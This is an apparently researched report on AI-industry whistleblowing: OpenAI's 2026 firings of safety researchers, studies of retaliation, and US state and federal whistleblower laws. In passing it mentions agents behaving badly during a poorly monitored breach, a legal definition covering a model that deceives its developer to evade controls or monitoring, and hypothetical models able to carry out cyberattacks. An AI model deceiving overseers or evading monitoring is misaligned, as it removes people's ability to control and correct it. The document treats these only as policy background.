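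Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July as its chief futurist, accepts part of this case. After the firings, he argued, as he had when criticizing the Right to Warn letter, that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. But he also thought OpenAI had made too little public, and said people needed to know what kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled before they could judge whether it justified such a drastic step.

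Achiam is right about this. Almost any company would be justified in dismissing an employee for sending a competitor the design of an unreleased model, but not for telling an invited investigator that a monitor had failed, even if the employee used the wrong app.

Evaluators who hear only the company's approved answers may miss what it would prefer to hide. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) presents the firings as evidence that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, because METR and Redwood's report revealed much about the scale of the July breach and how badly the agents behaved. But OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood in, and they called their own investigation "brief".

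METR declined to comment on the firings. It depends on AI companies for access, so its silence is not evidence for either side.

The researchers' defence also makes it less clear whether they were whistleblowers, because they say they acted within their jobs. If so, Korbak's conversations with METR were ordinary work, and OpenAI fired him for doing it. If he went beyond his instructions because he thought METR needed to know about a danger, he might count as a whistleblower, but OpenAI would be right that he broke its rules. State law may or may not cover such a contact.

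The firings may affect the outside investigations more than they affect the three careers. Korbak, Balesni and Wang say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and they ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The three are not neutral judges of how their colleagues feel, but an employee who hears that Korbak lost his job over his conversations with METR, without learning what he said, will probably tell the next evaluator less. Clear written rules would help even if OpenAI was right to fire all three.

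### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, another member of OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the same week. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's testing rules, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that his former colleagues worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that as the company hurried from one launch to the next, it was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (quoted in Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

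Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He blamed the company's culture more than any one rule. He was giving an opinion rather than disclosing a hidden fact, but he had seen 12 launches from the inside. His complaint about haste also fits what executives reportedly told the two employees who had warned about monitoring.

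Some online commenters were unimpressed. One proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they held and how many they had sold. Money may well explain why some people feel able to speak, since a researcher who has sold valuable shares depends on the company much less than a new recruit does. But the researcher's wealth has no bearing on whether OpenAI plans its launches carefully enough.

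That week the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the 2024 Right to Warn letter, advised people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. If they all did, the companies would lose their most persistent internal critics. Outsiders would also lose a way to learn about problems that only staff can see. For example, only people inside OpenAI could have noticed the poor monitoring before the July breach.

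### The letter from House Democrats

Twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October about the firings and the company's security incidents. They called Korbak, Balesni and Wang "apparent whistleblowers" and noted that OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

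The members also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to their letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. They asked the company to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place.

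The letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. Democrats were in the minority in the House and could not issue a subpoena on their own, so the company had no legal duty to reply. It does not appear to have published an answer by early December.

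## How often are whistleblowers punished, and how often does speaking up work?

Estimates of how many whistleblowers suffer retaliation range from about 8% to more than 80%, largely because researchers count different people and different kinds of retaliation. Famous whistleblowers such as Roger Boisjoly and Thomas Drake suffered badly, but newspapers rarely cover cases where a manager thanks an engineer for reporting a fault and fixes it.

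### Employees who exposed fraud

One of the highest estimates comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a draft of their 2010 *Journal of Finance* article. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, kept only those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed cases that looked frivolous, such as those that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to work out who had first revealed it.

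Someone other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud in 152 cases. Employees exposed 27 of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%. Auditors, whose job is to check the accounts, exposed only 10.5%, and the SEC about 7%. Employees have an advantage because they can come across fraud in their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it.

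In 82% of the cases where employees gave their names, the employee said that the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. That is 14 of only 17 people, because 10 of the 27 employees hid their identities. (The draft's introduction gives a higher share of hidden identities, but 17 named employees fits its other percentages.) Journalists who exposed frauds did much better. None of them moved to a worse job within a year, compared with 12% of similar journalists at the same publications.

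Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, had any effect, though with so few cases they could easily have missed a modest one. Financial rewards seem to have made more difference. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This mostly matters in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Frivolous lawsuits were no more common in healthcare, so the prospect of a reward does not seem to have led to many false claims. Successful claimants received an average of $46.7 million, based on only three cases, which paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million and took five to ten years.

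These results may not all apply to warnings about dangerous technology. Fraud is already illegal, and it usually leaves false records that an investigator can compare with the true ones. An engineer who thinks a machine has a 2% chance of killing someone may have no broken law or false record to point to. The sample also includes only companies whose shareholders sued, so it leaves out privately held companies and dangers that never affected a share price. The findings on rewards would apply only if a law paid people for safety information.

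Employees' better access to information probably carries over to technology projects. At Northeast Utilities, a company in the sample, an employee came across management's misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards.

### What surveys of employees show

According to the law firm Mahany & Ertl, 15% of American workers who had reported misconduct said in the 2009 National Business Ethics Survey that they had suffered retaliation, and 21% said so in 2013. Later editions recorded much higher rates, reaching 79% in 2020. Actual retaliation is very unlikely to have almost quadrupled in seven years, so changes in the survey's methods probably explain some of the increase.

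Federal employees fall in between. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares the agency's surveys from 1992 and 2010. Fewer employees said they had noticed wrongdoing in 2010 than in 1992. But in both years, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals.

Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe's 1999 survey of American whistleblowers found far worse treatment than general workplace surveys do. About two-thirds had lost their jobs or had to retire. Rothschild and Miethe specifically studied whistleblowers, while general surveys also include people who reported a colleague's false expense claim and never thought of it as whistleblowing. Retaliation was most severe when the misconduct was part of how the organisation regularly made its money.

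*Whistle-blowers face retaliation* reports a much lower figure, about 8%, for respondents who said they had experienced retaliation in a study co-authored by Marcia Miceli, who helped write the standard definition of whistleblowing. The risk was higher when the wrongdoing harmed the general public, when stopping it would hurt the company's performance, and when the company had not resolved the complaint. All three conditions could easily apply to a warning about a profitable but dangerous product. Anonymous whistleblowers also seemed more likely to be punished, possibly because managers considered them cowardly or disloyal.

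Retaliation is often much milder than dismissal. In another study that Miceli worked on, employees who reported retaliation described poor performance appraisals (15%), closer scrutiny by managers (14%), verbal harassment or intimidation (12%) and colleagues who stopped socialising with them (11%), according to INFORMS, an association for operations researchers. Women suffered more retaliation than men, and holding a powerful position did not protect them. Retaliation was more severe when the wrongdoing was serious.

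The retaliation rate also varies with whom the employee tells. In a survey described by Constantine Cannon (2013), another law firm, 17% of people who went first to their supervisor said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 27% of those who went to upper management and 40% of those who used a company hotline. The firm suggests that efforts to encourage whistleblowing may be increasing retaliation. But people probably use a hotline when the problem is more serious or they already distrust their boss, and they might have suffered just as much if they had gone to the boss.

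All these surveys measure what employees believe happened. An employee may mistake a deserved bad appraisal for revenge, or never learn that a manager blocked their promotion.

### Why the known cases mislead

Selection bias occurs when the cases that researchers can see differ systematically from those they cannot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 employees each notice a serious problem at work:

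| What the employee did | Employees | Suffered retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Said nothing | 600 | 0 |
| Reported it internally, and the company fixed it | 300 | 12 |
| Reported it internally without success, then gave up | 80 | 12 |
| Reported it internally without success, then told the press | 20 | 16 |

Employers punished 40 of the 400 people who reported a problem, or 10%, but a newspaper reader hears about only the 20 people in the last row and concludes that the rate is 80%. The reader would also think that internal reporting never works, although it solved 300 of the 400 reported problems, because it failed in every public case.

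But the 10% may be misleading too. Some of the 600 silent employees may have kept quiet because they knew their managers were vindictive. If half of the 600 would have suffered retaliation for speaking, the rate would have been 34% had all 1,000 employees reported what they saw. Dyck and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. People who choose to speak presumably expect to gain more than they lose, so their experience understates how much the average employee would lose by speaking.

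So famous cases exaggerate the danger for people who report problems. But even a perfect survey of those people could underestimate the danger others would face if they spoke up. Statistics on retaliation also leave out the problems that nobody reports, of which there are 600 in the example.

The same bias affects figures on what whistleblowers do first. Three-quarters of people who received SEC rewards had first tried to deal with the problem internally, according to *Call on AI companies*, a 2025 post from a campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders. This is good evidence that people who go to a regulator have usually tried their employer first, but it does not show that employers usually ignore internal reports, because someone whose company had promptly fixed the problem would have much less reason to contact the SEC.

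### Does speaking up work?

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the largest study of internal reporting, analysed nearly two million reports made inside more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting hotlines. Stubben and Welch treated a system as more active when more employees took part and supplied more information.

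Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines and paid less in fines, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre. A busy hotline may therefore not be a sign of trouble. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) compare such a company to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table. The parents hear more bad news than other parents, but early enough to help.

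This explanation is plausible, but the study can't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. A well-run company may encourage its staff to report problems and also break fewer laws, so the hotline might be more a sign of good management than a cause of the results. The reports also concern matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, and a company can deal with these promptly and still ignore an engineer who wants to delay its most important product.

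Evidence about AI whistleblowing consists mostly of selected cases. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six involving named people and 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists. Six of the anonymous cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. All six named people, who include Frances Haugen, Timnit Gebru and Shane Jones, tried internal channels first, and in each case the company changed something afterwards.

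A success rate of six out of six is weak evidence about the average whistleblower, since someone whose warning had no effect would be less likely to become known. AIWI also credits some people with changes that had other causes. It says Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" the EU and British laws on online platforms, which were already in draft when she went public.

Even a successful disclosure can harm the person who makes it. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. Of the six people AIWI names, three went on to found organisations and one still works for the same employer.

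AI companies could provide much better figures, because they know how many internal reports they receive and what they do about them. When AIWI compared six leading companies in 2025, none published this information.

### Who speaks up, and why

Research offers little support for the idea from fiction that whistleblowers are typically young. Rothschild and Miethe compared whistleblowers with employees who had noticed wrongdoing and kept silent, and found almost no demographic differences between the two groups.

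The fraud cases include people at both ends of the hierarchy. One informant was a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy. At ICG, a newly appointed chief executive forced the company to admit its misconduct and resigned after a few months.

Seniority may help a whistleblower be believed. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the financial analysts who exposed a fraud were already in a prestigious national ranking, compared with about 10% of other analysts who followed the same companies. Analysts work outside the companies they study, so they are only loosely comparable to a junior researcher. But an unknown 24-year-old would probably also find it harder to persuade people.

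Whistleblowers' motives are often mixed. Of the 17 named employees in the fraud study, five were involved in lawsuits that could bring them a reward, and about six may have wanted to avoid legal liability for the fraud. Five had sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether these five were fired for reporting the fraud internally or exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired.

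The former Dynegy trainee tried to make money from what he knew. He bet against the company's shares until he realised this broke insider-trading rules, then offered his information to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, but earned only a small consulting contract. His motives would give an investigator reason to check his evidence carefully, but they would have no bearing on whether the company's accounts were false.

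### What AI employees say about their own companies

Mousicos reports that in the 2026 survey by Movchan, the marketing agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. The headline describes these as safety concerns, but the question also covered concerns about a system's capabilities and accuracy, so some of the 82% may have kept quiet only about an exaggerated sales claim.

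The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes a similar problem in a study of engineers who recognised the risks but whose employers did not reward them for acting on what they knew. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, argues that companies need to change the conditions in which people build AI, because more training for individual engineers will not solve the problem.

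AIWI asked more directly about reporting channels when it interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies. It found that many did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, not dismissal. The interviews are good evidence that these fears exist but not of how common they are, because *Call on AI companies* does not give the number of interviews, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be more worried than their colleagues.

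A larger survey by AIWI and Coventry University could help. The organisers have invited staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to say what concerns they could raise, through which channels, and what would stop them. The survey is anonymous, and respondents do not have to name their employer. To keep out impostors, the organisers control how invitations reach people and ask trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published any results.

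The survey may still underestimate how worried people are. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) describes a consulting firm where employees rated aspects of their work and then discussed the same topics aloud with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, the employee gave a good score and then described a substantial concern. Even in the interview, employees softened their criticism and limited how much they said. An AI researcher who ticks "satisfied" on a question about her company's hotline may therefore have more to say in person. AIWI also offers private interviews.

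## Which laws now protect AI employees in the United States?

Congress has passed whistleblower laws for nuclear workers, airline staff and many other groups, but not for people who work on AI. An AI employee who reports a danger must rely on laws written for other problems or on one of three new state laws. Whether these laws protect her depends on where she works, what her job is, what she reports and whom she tells.

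### Securities law

Securities law covers safety problems only indirectly. An employee has to connect the danger to a false or misleading statement to investors, as Frances Haugen did. For example, a company might break securities law by telling investors that a model passed a safety test it had failed.

Two federal statutes forbid retaliation against people who report that a company is deceiving investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies listed on the stock market, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it also protects people who work for those companies' private contractors. Both groups can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers unlisted companies and provides more compensation, with double back pay for a whistleblower who wins. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018),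 the Court ruled that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Neither statute would normally protect an employee of an unlisted start-up who tells only her manager about the deception.

In 2024, the OpenAI whistleblowers relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which bars companies from using contracts to stop employees from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. The rule applies to both listed and unlisted companies, but it does not give employees a right to talk to a newspaper.

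Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable under trade-secret law for giving a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher could therefore hand over a file showing that her company had lied to investors about a test, but she could not count on this immunity if the file showed only that the model was dangerous.

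### The general laws of California and New York

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken a law or regulation. They can report this to a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and can testify to a public body holding an inquiry. CSU Dominguez Hills' workplace notice, *Whistleblower Protection Act*, describes employees as "the protected class of individuals", which leaves out independent contractors.

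The statute also forbids employers from punishing an employee for having reported a former employer, according to Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101*. That may slightly reassure people who fear an industry blacklist, but a company rarely has to explain why it didn't hire a known whistleblower.

New York's equivalent, Section 740 of the Labor Law, has been much broader since January 2022. It used to protect employees only if the employer had actually broken the law and the violation endangered the public, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains. It now protects employees who reasonably believe either that the employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022).

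Section 740 also covers former employees and individual independent contractors, under the definition in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*. Covering contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

These workers can report the practice to a supervisor or a public body, such as a legislator, regulator or prosecutor, and they can refuse to take part in it. Before going to a public body, they must normally try to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

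Neither New York's nor California's general whistleblower law protects someone who goes straight to a journalist. But New York protected researchers who warned the authorities about a dangerous but lawful AI model, while California, where most of the leading American AI companies are, did not.

### What SB 53 added in California

California narrowed this gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI as large. The list is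 probably longer now, because newer models generally take more computing to train.

The act gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
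2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or gets hurt.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people the definition covers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it could include everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent theft of model weights, or only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are likely to qualify, but no court has ruled on the definition, so an engineer whose job is a borderline case has to decide whether to speak without being sure of protection.

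A covered employee can report either a violation of the act or, even if the company has broken no law, a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from the lawful activities of the federal government.

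The employee can take her report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. According to the text on FindLaw, the company may not retaliate against her for reporting or use a contract to stop her. She needs only reasonable cause for her belief.

SB 53 bans only confidentiality agreements that block reports to the recipients listed in the statute. The public is not one of them, so Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* overstates the ban when it says the law covers agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly. Outside evaluators are not listed either, so the act would probably not cover conversations like the ones with METR that preceded Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI in October 2026. The act does not define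 "federal authority," and the institute warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on what it has found and done. Officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for reports that accuse them. A report made through this channel should reach the board, unlike Roger Boisjoly's memo about the O-rings, which few people saw.

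Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or through a yearly written notice that the employees acknowledge.

If a case reaches court, the employee may benefit most from SB 53's rules on proof. She has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal, though not necessarily the only one. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her for missing deadlines even if she had never reported anything. That would be enough for the company to win on this point under the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", but not under SB 53. The higher standard makes it much harder for a company to defend a pretext, but it applies only if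 the employee first made a protected disclosure.

A judge can also order the company to stop or undo the retaliation while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider whether the employee's treatment is frightening her colleagues into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. If the employee wins, the judge can make the company pay her legal fees.

SB 53's whistleblower section sets no penalty of its own, so the institute points to the existing maximum in Section 1102.5, which is $10,000 per employee for each violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. The fine is also small compared with the penalties for other violations of SB 53, which can reach $1 million each. A lawsuit should worry a company more than the fine, because a dismissed researcher could claim lost pay and possibly the value of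 lost shares.

### The arguments over SB 53

SB 53 also widened whistleblower protection by turning several voluntary safety promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Any frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Breaking any of these rules is now illegal, so Section 1102.5 protects every employee who reports a violation to the government, including those whose jobs don't involve safety.

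Jacob Hilton complained that an employee who noticed OpenAI skipping safety tests had nobody outside the company to tell. Such an employee can now tell the attorney general. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the July 2026 breach would have had a better claim to protection if they had reported a violation of the company's published framework rather than only a danger. But this protection depends on what the company has chosen to promise, and employees will find it hard to say that a company has broken a vague framework.

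There is also an argument for letting only safety staff report dangers that break no law, since they are likely to understand the risks best. The restriction also limits how many people can give company secrets to the state based on a theory. Blake Lemoine's belief that a chatbot was sentient would not meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk, whatever his job.

The Institute for Law & AI credits the act with most of these benefits but also lists many criticisms, and it worries most about the threshold. Read literally, the act does not protect an employee who warns of a lawful danger that would kill 49 people, while New York's law can apply when a single person is at risk of serious harm. An employee may also be unable to tell whether a new kind of accident would cost $900 million or $1.1 billion, and if she guesses wrong, she may lose her job without a remedy. The reasonable-cause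 test should protect an honest and careful mistake, but she would have to persuade a judge that her estimate was careful.

The other conditions exclude some very large harms. If a model gave hospitals bad advice about doses and 200 patients died over a year, those deaths would probably not count, because they did not come from a single incident and the model did not cause them in any of the three listed ways. The institute also thinks the act excludes a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however destructive.

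That exclusion could matter in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case of a model that will carry out cyberattacks after a little manipulation. An employee who reported only the danger might not be protected, because a person had to manipulate the model. She would have a stronger claim to protection if she reported that the company had broken its own framework or lied about following it.

The act does not protect contractors, although some who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are employees. It also does not protect outside evaluators, even if they take part in a government investigation. An employee can use the anonymous channel if she acts in good faith, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. If the company works out who she is, which may be easy when few people can use the channel, she could lose her job over a sincere but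 poorly supported report.

Even a protected report may achieve little. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company is dangerous but has broken no law, and the institute found no federal agency with established authority over such risks. In the 1981 survey that Near and Miceli cited, employees cared more about getting results than about protection from retaliation, so this lack of clear authority may discourage them from reporting as much as the small fine does.

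SB 53 is clearly better than California's earlier protections. Its weakest provision is the one written specifically for dangers that break no law, and lawmakers could improve it considerably by adopting New York's test.

### Illinois and Connecticut

Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its whistleblower section copies the definition of a covered employee, the threshold for a catastrophic risk and the anonymous internal reporting channel from California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* wrongly presents the channel as an advance on California's law.

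Illinois adds the state's emergency management agency as a recipient of disclosures. But its section leaves out California's clauses on the burden of proof, lawyers' fees and temporary court orders. The act creates no right to sue for violations, and its fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to matters such as false statements and missing audits, not to retaliation.

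Illinois employees will often be better protected by the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends. Its text, as given in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount. The employee does not need to work in safety and can report the concern to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member.

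An employee may be able to report concerns to an outside evaluator. The Whistleblower Act also covers reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the report. An evaluator with a contract to test the company's models seems to fit this description, though legislators may not have had evaluators in mind.

SB 315 also adds a sentence that forbids retaliation against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI act. Unlike the Whistleblower Act's main clauses, this sentence does not specify who must receive the disclosure. An employee who told a newspaper that her company had lied in its safety report could argue that the sentence protects her. She would be taking a serious risk, because a court might decide that the legislature meant only the recipients named in the main clauses.

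Connecticut has a weaker law, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). Its whistleblower section took effect on 1 October, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

California forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee, whereas Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) forbids the developer to make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation. A company that dismissed someone for warning of a danger that broke no law, without relying on any such policy, could therefore argue that it had not broken the new section. Connecticut's older whistleblower law does forbid retaliation, but it mainly protects employees who report suspected law-breaking to a public body.

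The Connecticut act also names no outside recipient for reports about lawful dangers. The relevant clause covers retaliation by managers and by colleagues who can investigate, so it seems to be written for internal reports. The act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a model that evades control, although the employees it covers include people whose job is to prevent this. The maximum fine is $1,000 per violation, a tenth of California's, but the attorney general can also ask a court to order the company to stop.

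### New York's RAISE Act

Accounts of New York's new AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, disagree on whether it protects whistleblowers. Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* says it protects employees who report serious risks, while the law firm Davis Polk lists the lack of such protections as a difference from California's law.

Davis Polk is right about the current law, and the other account describes an earlier version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed a section that had protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers. The amended text published by the New York State Senate has ten sections, on subjects such as transparency, incident reports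 and fines, and none protects whistleblowers.

Section 740 still protects New York's AI workers, because the RAISE Act leaves their rights under other laws intact. In some ways Section 740 is better than the special clause they lost, which covered risks of "critical harm". The original act defined that as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and Section 740 has no such threshold. But New York's workers don't get the anonymous internal channel and monthly updates that California requires.

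The RAISE Act will indirectly help whistleblowers when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and forbids them from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, so an employee who reports a breach of these rules will be reporting a violation of law. Members of the public, including employees, will also be able to report incidents to a new state office, but an employee's protection would still come from Section 740.

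On 17 September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. She named no company or investigation. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) adds that her office can enforce the state's data-security law and act on alleged violations of federal laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In November she set up a unit that will enforce the RAISE Act, among other duties, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

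Anyone with inside knowledge can answer the appeal, but the law does not protect everyone who does so equally. Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco tells James's office about a catastrophic risk at her company, which has broken no law. Section 740 is a New York employment law and would probably not cover her. SB 53 protects reports to federal authorities and to "the Attorney General", which in a California statute presumably means California's, so it would probably not cover a report to New York's. The researcher would be safer reporting to her own state or staying anonymous. If she also believed that the company had broken a law, Section 1102.5 would help, because it covers reports to a government agency and does not require that the agency be Californian.

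### A danger worth $200 million

An employee on a frontier developer's safety team and an individual contractor who tests its models both conclude from the tests that a new model, acting without human direction, could break into a city's water system. They estimate that a break-in would cause $200 million in damage and that untreated water would make some residents ill but seriously harm no more than 50. Their belief is reasonable, and the company has broken no law.

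The table sets out whether California's or New York's whistleblower laws would protect each of them from retaliation for telling four different people.

| Who speaks | A manager | The state attorney general | An outside evaluator | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee in California | No | No | No | No |
| Contractor in California | No | No | No | No |
| Safety employee in New York | Yes | Yes, normally after telling a supervisor | No | No |
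| Contractor in New York | Yes | Yes, normally after telling a supervisor | No | No |

SB 53 doesn't protect the California employee, but only because the damage she expects is too small. She is a covered employee, and an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three kinds of incident the act lists, but $200 million is well below the act's $1 billion threshold. If she reasonably estimated the damage at $1.2 billion, the act would protect her when she told her manager or the attorney general, though the contractor would still have no protection.

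New York's law would protect them both because unsafe water is a danger to public health. The company's lawyers might argue that a risk from an unreleased model is not "specific" enough, but the test results would be the best evidence against that argument. If the only risk were that the model could steal $200 million from banks, it would be much harder to call the theft a danger to health or safety, and the New York answers could change to "No" as well.

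The California employee's position would improve if the company had also broken a law. Suppose the company was a large frontier developer that had published a framework promising not to release any model that could attack a water system, and then released this one. Breaking that promise would violate SB 53. Both she and a colleague in the sales department could report the violation to their managers or the attorney general.

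The evaluator might understand the test results better than anyone else on the list. But neither state's law would protect the employee or the contractor for telling the evaluator, even if the company had hired the evaluator to look for such dangers.

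## What would the proposed federal laws add?

The strongest federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors in every state who tell the government that a company is ignoring a serious danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed it or any rival bill.

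### What people could report, and to whom

The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise get hold of an AI system at or beyond the state of the art. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's weak defences against foreign spies would fit this definition closely, and he would not have needed to show that the company had broken a law.

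Under the bill, an AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar threshold for such a danger. The person reporting a violation needs only a reasonable belief that it occurred.

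Read literally, though, this clause covers the company's failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. Suppose a tester tells her manager on Monday that a model will help people make a nerve agent, and the company fires her on Tuesday. Its lawyers could argue that it had not yet had time to respond badly, so she had reported no AI violation. A judge might well reject such a harsh reading, but Congress could rule it out by protecting reports of the danger itself.

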